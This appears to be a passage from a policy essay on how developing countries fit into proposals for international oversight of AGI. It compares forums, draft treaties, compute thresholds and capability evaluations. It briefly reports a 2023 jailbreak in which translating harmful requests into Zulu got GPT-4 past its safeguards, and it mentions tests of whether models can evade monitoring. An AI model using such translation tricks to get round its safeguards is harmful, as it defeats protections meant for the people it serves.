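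Developing countries have therefore claimed a right to develop AI but not specifically AGI, and most of their practical requests are for computing power, representation and help with safety. Their silence about AGI isn't consent to a ban. The BRICS warning about concentration suggests they would object to a treaty reserving AGI for two countries. A halt for every country would fit that warning better, because no small group would then control AGI.

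### Who takes part now

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, compared participation in seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN, such as the OECD's AI principles. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118, mostly in the Global South, were party to none. No more than seven countries could have been party to all seven, because one was a G7 statement that only the group's seven members could join. The comparison also left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, which had support from nearly every country.

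The figure of 118 is harder to explain away. Only three African countries endorsed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on the safety of frontier AI. Attendance has improved since then, but less than one might expect. Twelve of Africa's 54 countries endorsed the AI Impact Summit's declaration. Of the UN's 193 members, 103 did not endorse it, including Nigeria, Pakistan and South Africa, though some of them may have chosen to stay out.

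The UN has since created two bodies open to all countries, both through a General Assembly resolution of August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts from around the world, which assesses AI's risks and benefits but doesn't recommend policies. Its preliminary report came out in July 2026, according to the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory*. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all UN members can discuss AI. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI, so their remit excludes the uses of AGI that governments would fear most.

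In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced China's own proposal, a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. It appeals to developing countries partly because China offers them technology and training. Members could gain a good deal from this, but an organization hosted by a country that builds frontier AI is unlikely to be neutral about who else may build it.

Smaller groups have done most of the recent work on frontier AI. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which the US administration calls "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). That month six American companies signed the White House accord, which The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes as mainly self-regulation. In November, French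 President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

| Forum | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Assesses evidence |
| Global Dialogue | All UN members | Holds discussions |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China and states that join it | Promotes cooperation and training |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Holds talks, shares news of incidents |
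| White House accord | US government, six American companies | Sets voluntary commitments |
| Paris Call | 18 heads of state or government, 11 AI leaders | Sets voluntary principles |

None of these forums can forbid anyone to build AGI. The governments and companies that could slow frontier AI meet mostly in forums that don't include Kenya. Kenya does have a seat in other forums, but nobody there can make those governments and companies slow down.

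A small group's principles can also affect countries that never signed them. Macron wants to make agreement to the Paris Call's principles a condition for market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. If European governments did this, a Kenyan developer who wanted European customers would have to follow principles that Kenya might have had no part in writing. The condition might be sensible, since customers deserve safe products, but Kenya would have a strong claim to comment on it before it was adopted.

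Guterres has tried to involve the wider UN membership in the problem of frontier AI. In Bridgetown he asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, has explained that this would be a structure countries could use to build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Low-income countries badly need such help. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that they have six teams for responding to cyber incidents, while high-income countries have 500. But the framework wouldn't settle who may build AGI.

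It may also fail. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to finish the work. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) recalls that when governments discussed AI at a UN summit in 2024, they neither wanted an ambitious new institution nor had the money for one. Chesterman, who was the principal researcher for the UN advisory body, thinks major changes to global institutions usually follow a crisis. There is a little more interest now. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the 2026 General Assembly, compared with three in 2017.

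### Why include countries that don't build frontier AI

The most practical reason for inclusion is that an agreement may need the cooperation of countries that didn't make it, as Castro's refusal to admit inspectors showed. American officials worry that companies will divert chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Customs officers in those countries can do far more about this than officials in Washington, and their governments have more reason to help enforce a rule they accepted than one made without them. Inclusion doesn't guarantee compliance. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still built a bomb, but inspectors were in the country and found discrepancies in its plutonium declarations in 1992, long before its first test.

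People in developing countries also have knowledge that frontier states need. In 2023 researchers at Brown University got GPT-4 to answer harmful requests by translating them into languages such as Zulu, in which its safeguards worked poorly. South African testers would have been well placed to notice this before release. This is a good argument for including them in testing, but a weaker one for giving their government a say in a treaty, since a company can hire people who speak Zulu.

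Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that countries with no frontier laboratory today, such as India, Brazil and Singapore, could help determine whether highly capable AI causes a catastrophe. They might build their own supercomputers or host data centers that foreign developers use. People there could also adapt powerful open models or rate the answers that developers use to train models.

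The argument about data centers has held up better than the one about supercomputers. Abungu, Malonza and Adan pointed out that India had built 18 supercomputers under a national program, but frontier work now needs far more computing power than such machines provide. Data centers have become so important that the American chip rule of November 2026 covers those outside the United States that have large Chinese customers. A host government can inspect a data center, cut off its electricity or ignore what goes on inside, so it would be wise to get that government's agreement before the chips are installed.

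Exclusion can also make countries hostile to rules that would protect them. Abungu, Malonza and Adan describe how developing countries have changed international rules by spreading a persuasive account of their interests. In climate talks, they argued that moving away from fossil fuels would hinder their growth. In disputes over patents, they argued that public health should come first, and in 2001 World Trade Organization members affirmed that governments could license cheaper copies of patented medicines. If developing countries came to believe that AGI was essential for their development and that rich countries were keeping it from them, they might oppose any limit on it. A treaty drafted in secret by two frontier states would make that belief much easier to spread.

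### Why keep the table small

Small groups can negotiate much faster than large ones. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to agree on a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. More than 100 countries later joined. In the 1990s, a conference of several dozen states spent more than two years trying to agree on a ban on the remaining tests. Every member had to agree, and India refused. Supporters got the text through the UN General Assembly in 1996, but the treaty still isn't in force.

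The comparison makes the small group look somewhat more effective than it was, because the 1963 negotiators left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. India is also not solely to blame for the later treaty's delay, since the United States and China have signed it but never ratified it. Including more countries may slow an agreement down, but the most powerful states can also delay one by themselves.

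Developing countries also don't always agree with each other. BRICS foreign ministers failed to issue a joint statement in May 2026 because they were divided over the war in Iran (*Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers’ Meeting*, 2026). Talks on AGI with all developing countries could easily stall over a dispute unrelated to AI.

Secrecy is another advantage of negotiating in a small group. Kennedy might not have been able to offer to remove the missiles from Turkey if the Turkish government had been present. Negotiators working on AGI might need to discuss how thieves could steal a model's weights or how intelligence agencies find hidden data centers, and it would be reckless to do this in front of 190 delegations. But the details of detection can stay secret while the rule is public, because governments can judge whether Brazil should have to stop its research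 without knowing how a spy satellite works.

The best argument for letting only a few governments negotiate the rules is that those governments have the most leverage. If 190 governments voted to halt AGI research and the United States and China refused, the work in California and Beijing would continue. A deal between those two would change frontier research the same week. But this assumes that the two governments control their companies. Chesterman observes that a small number of private companies decide what frontier AI to build, how fast to build it and when to release it, though states keep considerable power over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves. Negotiations between only two governments might therefore leave out some of the people whose decisions matter most.

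### Few first, then many

Speed and leverage are good reasons for the United States and China to start without other countries, provided that they restrict only themselves. They can pause their own training without Brazil's agreement, but they need it to forbid Brazil to train a model. Refusing to sell Brazil chips until it signs is a poor substitute for its consent. A very dangerous project might justify temporary pressure without consent, but the two governments would owe other countries an explanation and an early chance to contest it.

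Countries that join negotiations late can still change the terms. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva. The drafts mentioned nuclear disarmament only in the preamble. After countries such as Mexico and Sweden pressed for more, the superpowers moved it into the body of the treaty as Article VI. The other governments had influence because the superpowers wanted their signatures. They settled for a promise to negotiate disarmament, with no deadline, and had much less to bargain with once they had signed.

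## Proposals for international oversight of AGI research

No international body can order a laboratory to stop training a dangerous model. Proposals to change this range from a single laboratory owned by many states to a worldwide halt. How a developing country would fare under each depends partly on who may do the research, who decides, what countries lose by staying out, how anyone checks compliance, and how the restriction ends.

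### A halt for every country

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains 15 articles, with commentary, that would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people know how to control it. MIRI wants the halt to begin before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, so the treaty would also rule out most serious work on AGI.

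The draft would regulate training runs by compute and ban any above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data for review, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. Governments can't recall weights that people have downloaded, but they can try to stop anyone from making those models much stronger.

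Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a facility open to monitoring. They could still use the chips to run existing models. Members could normally buy AI chips, while sellers would normally have to refuse non-members. The United States and China would both have to approve any transfer of chip-making equipment, even between members.

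The treaty would also restrict research, including work on better ways to train general-purpose models, methods of spreading training over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Members couldn't fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. MIRI concedes that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argues that a limit on compute alone wouldn't last, because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold a year. The right to science requires a serious reason for any limit on what people may study, and this is one, but the restriction would still be heavy. For example, a mathematician in Nairobi might have to stop proving theorems about learning algorithms if the results made training much more efficient.

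These limits are the same for rich and developing countries, so the treaty wouldn't reserve AGI for anyone. Members would have a much less equal say in its decisions. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would set policy, appoint the head of the technical agency and have a veto over the agency's decisions. The two could invite others to join the council. They could also amend the treaty without other members' consent, and would only have to consider their suggestions. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, an amendment binds only the members that ratify it.

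MIRI has practical reasons for a council of two, since the technology changes quickly and no halt could work without the United States and China. Those reasons support letting the council act fast in an emergency, but they don't support letting it change Brazil's permanent obligations.

A country that stayed out of the treaty would lose its chip supply, and if it seemed to be pursuing superintelligence, any member could take "protective actions" against it, starting with measures such as sanctions and escalating as far as sabotage or air strikes on data centers. The draft describes such force as self-defense and requires it to be proportionate and a last resort. Israel also claimed self-defense when it bombed the Iraqi nuclear research center in 1981, but the Security Council condemned the attack. Members of a treaty can promise not to retaliate against one another, but they can't remove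 a non-member's protection under the UN Charter.

A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment before it left. It could still face protective actions afterward.

The treaty has no end date. MIRI suggests that governments might lift the halt once researchers had years of success in solving alignment problems (problems in making AI pursue the goals people intend), experts agreed that the methods worked, and strong controls on misuse were in place. It also suggests waiting for a globally monitored AI project. All members could attend a review conference every three years, but the council would decide whether to relax the limits. For a developing country, the end of the halt is a greater concern than the halt itself, because the United States and China could then set the terms on which everyone resumed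 research.

### A narrow rule for extreme risks

In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026), writing for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, proposes a much lighter arrangement with three layers. Binding rules would cover only the risk that people lose control of a frontier system and the risk that someone uses one to cause biological, cyber or military harm. Governments and companies would cooperate voluntarily on safety tests, incident reports and technical standards. Everything else, including industrial policy, would remain a national matter.

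The binding rules would apply to a system only if its training compute exceeded a threshold set between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP and it had shown capabilities "well beyond the prior state of the art". American, Chinese, European and open models would all face the same rules. Hardly any developing country except China could reach that threshold soon, so most would accept a treaty that did not restrict their own projects.

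Stauffacher takes bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis as a model. Regulators agreed on stricter standards for banks whose failure could endanger the global financial system, and left most other banking rules to individual countries. They identify these banks using measures such as size and judgments about how hard a bank would be to replace. The comparison is useful for deciding what to regulate but little help in making the rules binding, because the Basel Committee, which writes the banking standards, can't enforce them. Countries adopt them through their own laws.

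Stauffacher doubts that most nations would accept a binding regime that looked like an attempt by the leading countries to stop others from catching up. The treaty would therefore combine safety obligations with access to AI, through shared regional computing, public funding for open models and help with adapting them. Stauffacher wants this support to be "real, funded, and early" because many developing countries think nuclear suppliers broke a similar promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

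The proposal is clearer about which systems it would cover than about what their developers would have to do. Its capability test is also flawed because it compares models with the state of the art. If an American company built a model that could design a deadly virus and a Brazilian laboratory matched it a year later, the Brazilian model would be just as dangerous but not well beyond the state of the art. A list of dangerous capabilities would be a better test.

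The UN's new scientific panel would review the threshold on a fixed schedule. Governments would have to widen its mandate first, because it doesn't currently recommend policies.

### The same cap for everyone

Founding Fuel's *India's AI Gambit*, an essay also published by the Indian think tank NatStrat, urges India to rally the Global South behind an "AI of Humanity Agreement". The first of the agreement's three tiers would set a worldwide cap of 10²⁸ FLOP on training and 10²¹ FLOP on inference (running a finished model). The essay calls this an inverse Non-Proliferation Treaty because it would give no state special privileges. The cap would initially last ten years, with reviews every five, and would need expert validation and rigorous audits.

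The training cap would not restrict India for now. According to the essay, the cap is 100,000 times what India's current language models use, and a shortage of money, energy, chips or talent would limit India long before the cap did.

The cap wouldn't hold back the United States or China either. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would occupy about 2.9 million H100s for 100 days at 40 percent of their peak throughput. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost $87 billion and equal about a sixth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

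A limit on inference could take effect much sooner, depending on what it counts. A model that performs 10¹² operations per token would reach 10²¹ operations after a billion tokens. A billion tokens is a lot for one task but very little for a national health service.

Treating countries equally doesn't settle where the limit should be. MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP also treats them equally, but it is 10,000 times lower than this proposal's limit. A government could sincerely object to a privileged club of countries and still need another argument for choosing between the two limits.

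### Inspection agencies

An international agency could police any of these limits without doing AI research itself. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence projects above a certain level of capability or compute. More recent calls for independent oversight, such as Guterres's in November 2026, don't go that far.

Robert Trager and colleagues (2023) proposed an agency that would certify countries instead of companies. A government would qualify by adopting and enforcing adequate safety rules. Members would refuse to buy products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Any country could qualify regardless of income, and the agency would not have to visit every data center. But a poor country might fail to qualify because it lacked trained regulators, even if nobody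 there was doing anything dangerous. The agency would need to train and perhaps pay some of those regulators.

Developing countries also have a stake in who can order an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member executive council votes to stop it. The council reserves seats for Africa, Asia and Latin America. In MIRI's draft, a challenge inspection needs the approval of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centers. Each would also watch the other with spies and satellites, but a country like Brazil would have to rely on what they chose to report. A developing country negotiating over MIRI's draft should probably make the chemical weapons rule its first request, ahead of money.

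### What inspectors could check

The first task would be to find the chips. MIRI thinks that intelligence agencies can probably locate data centers with 10,000 H100s or more, partly from their size and power use. Clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. Because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, inspectors could also track new chips from the factory to the data center.

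Inspectors would then have to establish what the chips were doing. With current methods, chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that only run one. If inspectors limited the speed of the connections between chips, large training runs would become impractical, but a hospital could keep using its AI system. This would be valuable to developing countries because export controls can't separate the two uses. Inspectors could also rerun samples of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Monitoring devices built into the chips might eventually replace some visits, but MIRI expects secure ones to take another two to five years to develop.

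Research is harder to monitor than data centers because researchers can develop ideas without large facilities. MIRI proposes that inspectors interview researchers and keep track of where they work. It estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a number small enough to make this conceivable, though it would be intrusive. Member countries would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

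Companies and governments may not let inspectors see enough. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got unusually deep access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A company that keeps such evidence from the public would be even more reluctant to show it to a foreign government's inspectors.

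Military secrets create a similar problem. In June 2026, attackers struck commercial data centers in the Gulf because their computing power supported one side's military operations, according to Stauffacher, and the damage disrupted banks and transport in neighboring countries. If an army and a hospital share a data center, the government may refuse to let inspectors in, and an enemy may treat the whole building as a target.

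### Joint projects

Several countries could do the research together. The usual model is CERN, which 12 European states founded near Geneva in 1954 because none of them could easily afford large particle accelerators alone. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote. India, Pakistan and Brazil are associate members, which pay less and have no vote.

If countries paid in proportion to their income, almost all of them could afford to join a shared AI project. Rwanda produces about 0.013 percent of the world's output, so its share of a $100 billion project would be about $13 million. Stauffacher recommends shared research facilities of this kind to give poorer countries access. In November 2025 the European Commission launched a pilot for a "CERN for AI" with about €107 million, little more than Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a day.

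CERN is a poor model for dangerous research. Its founding convention requires it to publish its results and avoid military work. An AGI laboratory that published everything would let anyone with enough chips copy its methods. Its members would have to trust it much more if it kept secrets. CERN also has no power to stop others from building accelerators, and a joint AGI project that could not stop other AGI projects would add another competitor.

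In a 2023 proposal, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis describe a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would prohibit such work everywhere else and share the benefits. This would end the race to develop advanced AI and leave only one site to protect from theft, which would be heavily guarded. But enforcing the ban would require as much inspection as MIRI's proposed halt, and if the consortium misjudged a danger, no competing laboratory would have the expertise to correct it.

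The United States proposed a similar monopoly for nuclear technology in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. A monopoly on AGI would be easier to negotiate before anyone has AGI, because nobody would have to give it up.

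Control of a joint AGI project would be the hardest thing to agree on. In 2025 William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggested learning from Intelsat, an organization that 11 countries created in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States initially held 61 percent of it, and its share fell as more countries joined. The United States would find weighted votes much easier to accept than one vote per country, but weighted votes would give Rwanda almost no influence. A compromise might weight votes on budgets by contribution and require approval from a majority of countries, including a majority of developing countries, before the project deployed a dangerous system.

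The proposals compare as follows:

| Design | Who may do the research | Who decides | What non-members lose | How anyone checks | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | Nobody above the limit | United States and China | Chips, and possibly protection from attack | Inspectors, chip tracking, intelligence, interviews | When the two agree that it is safe |
| ICT4Peace's narrow rule | Anyone, with duties at the top | UN members, advised by a scientific panel | Probably help with access | Mainly shared tests and reports | Regular reviews of the threshold |
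| Equal cap | Anyone below the cap | Open to negotiation | Open to negotiation | Audits | After ten years, unless renewed |
| Certification agency | Anyone in a certified country | Member states | Trade in AI products and perhaps chips | Inspection of national rules | Depends on the treaty |
| CERN for AI | The project and everyone else | Member states | A share in the project | Little need for checks | Members may leave |
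| International monopoly | Only the joint project | Member states, perhaps by weighted vote | The right to build and the benefits | As for a halt | Depends on the treaty |

### Two training runs in Brazil

Suppose Brazil wants to train two models. The first, a Portuguese-language model for its health service, would take 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 87 H100s running for 100 days at 40 percent of their peak performance. The chips would cost about $2.6 million. The second, a large general-purpose model, would take 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly twice outside estimates for GPT-4. It would need about 14,500 H100s for the same period, and those chips would cost $434 million.

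| Design | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | Needs American and Chinese permission | Prohibited |
| ICT4Peace's narrow rule | Free | Free |
| Equal cap | Free | Free |
| Certification agency | Allowed under certified national rules | Allowed if it meets the safety rules |
| CERN for AI | Free | Free, or done jointly |
| International monopoly | Probably free | Probably only inside the joint project |

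Under MIRI's draft, Brazil could carry out the smaller run with permission if it trained the health model from scratch. Using the same compute to adapt an open-weight model that predates the treaty would exceed the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP on such adaptation, even though most development economists advise adapting existing models. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less compute. The agency could also make an exception for medical technology, but either superpower could veto it.

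The permission requirement would also affect work that developing countries already do. India's current models take about 10²³ FLOP, if the equal cap is 100,000 times what they use. An Indian laboratory repeating such a run would need a Chinese inspector's signature, which India's government would find hard to accept after decades of tension with China. Inspectors from a neutral agency could check the same code and data.

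If Brazil refused to join MIRI's treaty, the treaty couldn't legally bind it, but member countries would stop selling it chips. They would also assume the larger run was an attempt to build superintelligence, and might eventually use force to stop it. All the other designs except the monopoly would leave the larger run alone or allow it under conditions.

### Thresholds and better algorithms

All these answers assume that training compute is a reasonable guide to danger. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer gave strong reasons to doubt this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, adds Kaplan's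 prediction that a developer might stay at the frontier without a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

Brazil's larger run would therefore use at least half as much compute as some models near the frontier, and perhaps more than some of them. It might still not produce a frontier model, because Brazil lacks Anthropic's methods and data. But a compute threshold doesn't account for that difference, and Brazil could close the gap if it learned or stole those methods.

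Better algorithms also weaken any fixed compute limit. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will fit under a limit L after log(10²⁶/L) ÷ log(g) years. MIRI uses g = 3. Progress may now be faster, because AI systems do a growing share of AI research. In passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. If algorithms were also improving at twice the earlier pace, a threefold annual gain would become ninefold.

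| Limit | Years at threefold gains | Years at ninefold gains |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 10²² FLOP | 8.4 | 4.2 |

The last row is the most worrying for inspectors. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored, can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then in a little over eight years that week of computing would be enough to train the equivalent of a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

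These facts count most against the equal cap. At 10²⁸ FLOP, it is already at least 100 times the compute that most of this year's Claude models used. If training efficiency tripled every year for ten years, a run of that size would be equivalent to one about 59,000 times larger today, so the cap would be even less restrictive at the end of its term than at the start.

ICT4Peace's narrow rule also has a serious flaw. A system must meet both of the rule's conditions, so a very capable model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would not be covered. Most of this year's Claude models would fall outside the rule, although the largest may not. A LessWrong commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic's statement about "most" models does not rule out its strongest ones having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The simplest fix would be to cover any system that meets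 either condition. Stauffacher expects fixed numbers to lose their value and wants regular reviews, but a review every few years would be too slow.

MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low enough to cover today's leading models, but it has lost much of its safety margin. MIRI set it below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025. After 16 months of threefold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can do what took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ then, so a developer could now presumably train something better than DeepSeek-V3 within the limit. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical agency could lower the limit immediately for 30 days. The ban on algorithmic research, the treaty's most intrusive part, is meant to slow the efficiency gains and so keep the compute limits useful.

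An international monopoly would have the same difficulty, because its members would still need to recognize forbidden projects outside it. Certification could reduce the difficulty if the agency updated its standards often. A CERN for AI that didn't forbid outside projects wouldn't need a threshold.

backslashN argues that Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for most agreements that rely on verifying compute. If small clusters are enough to train dangerous models, it is no longer safe to publish better algorithms and simply watch the big data centers. This seems right about limits on single runs. It is less convincing about chips in general, because Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Companies use enormous numbers of chips for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for good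 results. A treaty that tracked a developer's total supply of chips would notice that work even if no single run was large.

Regulators could respond to better algorithms by lowering the threshold. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that rules on large developers use 10²⁵ FLOP instead of the 10²⁶ in California's and New York's laws. A lower threshold would cover more projects in developing countries, including Brazil's larger run. At 10²⁴ FLOP or below, it would also start to cover models that India needs for its own languages. The rule could still be fair if those projects only had to report what they were doing and pass a quick test. A ban on projects above the threshold would penalize poorer countries for algorithmic progress made by others.

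### Measuring what a model can do

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on levels of pretraining loss that they wouldn't go below until they could monitor and understand their models well enough. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and a lower loss means better predictions. Unlike a compute threshold, a loss threshold would take account of better algorithms.

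Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. It can't detect gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored only 137 on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index, while o3 scored 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for a low loss. Loss also depends on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, this makes different companies' figures hard to compare, which would be a further difficulty for an international agency.

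Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other checks. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access to unreleased models. They would measure general capability after training, test whether a model could evade monitoring, and track how much AI was accelerating AI research. A company might also wait before using a new model to develop its successor. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit such evaluators, according to 机器之心.

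These checks fit the danger much better than counting operations, but most of them come after training, when a dangerous model already exists and someone could steal it. MIRI would also prefer to limit capabilities directly, but it proposes limiting compute instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. An agency would probably need both kinds of check. Brazil could report its larger run in advance, show that it could protect the weights, and then let evaluators test the model before anyone used it widely. The agency could require the same of Anthropic, including for models trained with less compute than Brazil's.

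Such a system would depend heavily on who the evaluators were. If they all came from American companies and institutes, Brazil would have reason to suspect them of protecting American firms from competition. Training evaluators from developing countries and sending them to California as well as São Paulo would cost far less than building a frontier laboratory. It would also give those countries their own evidence about how dangerous the leading models are.
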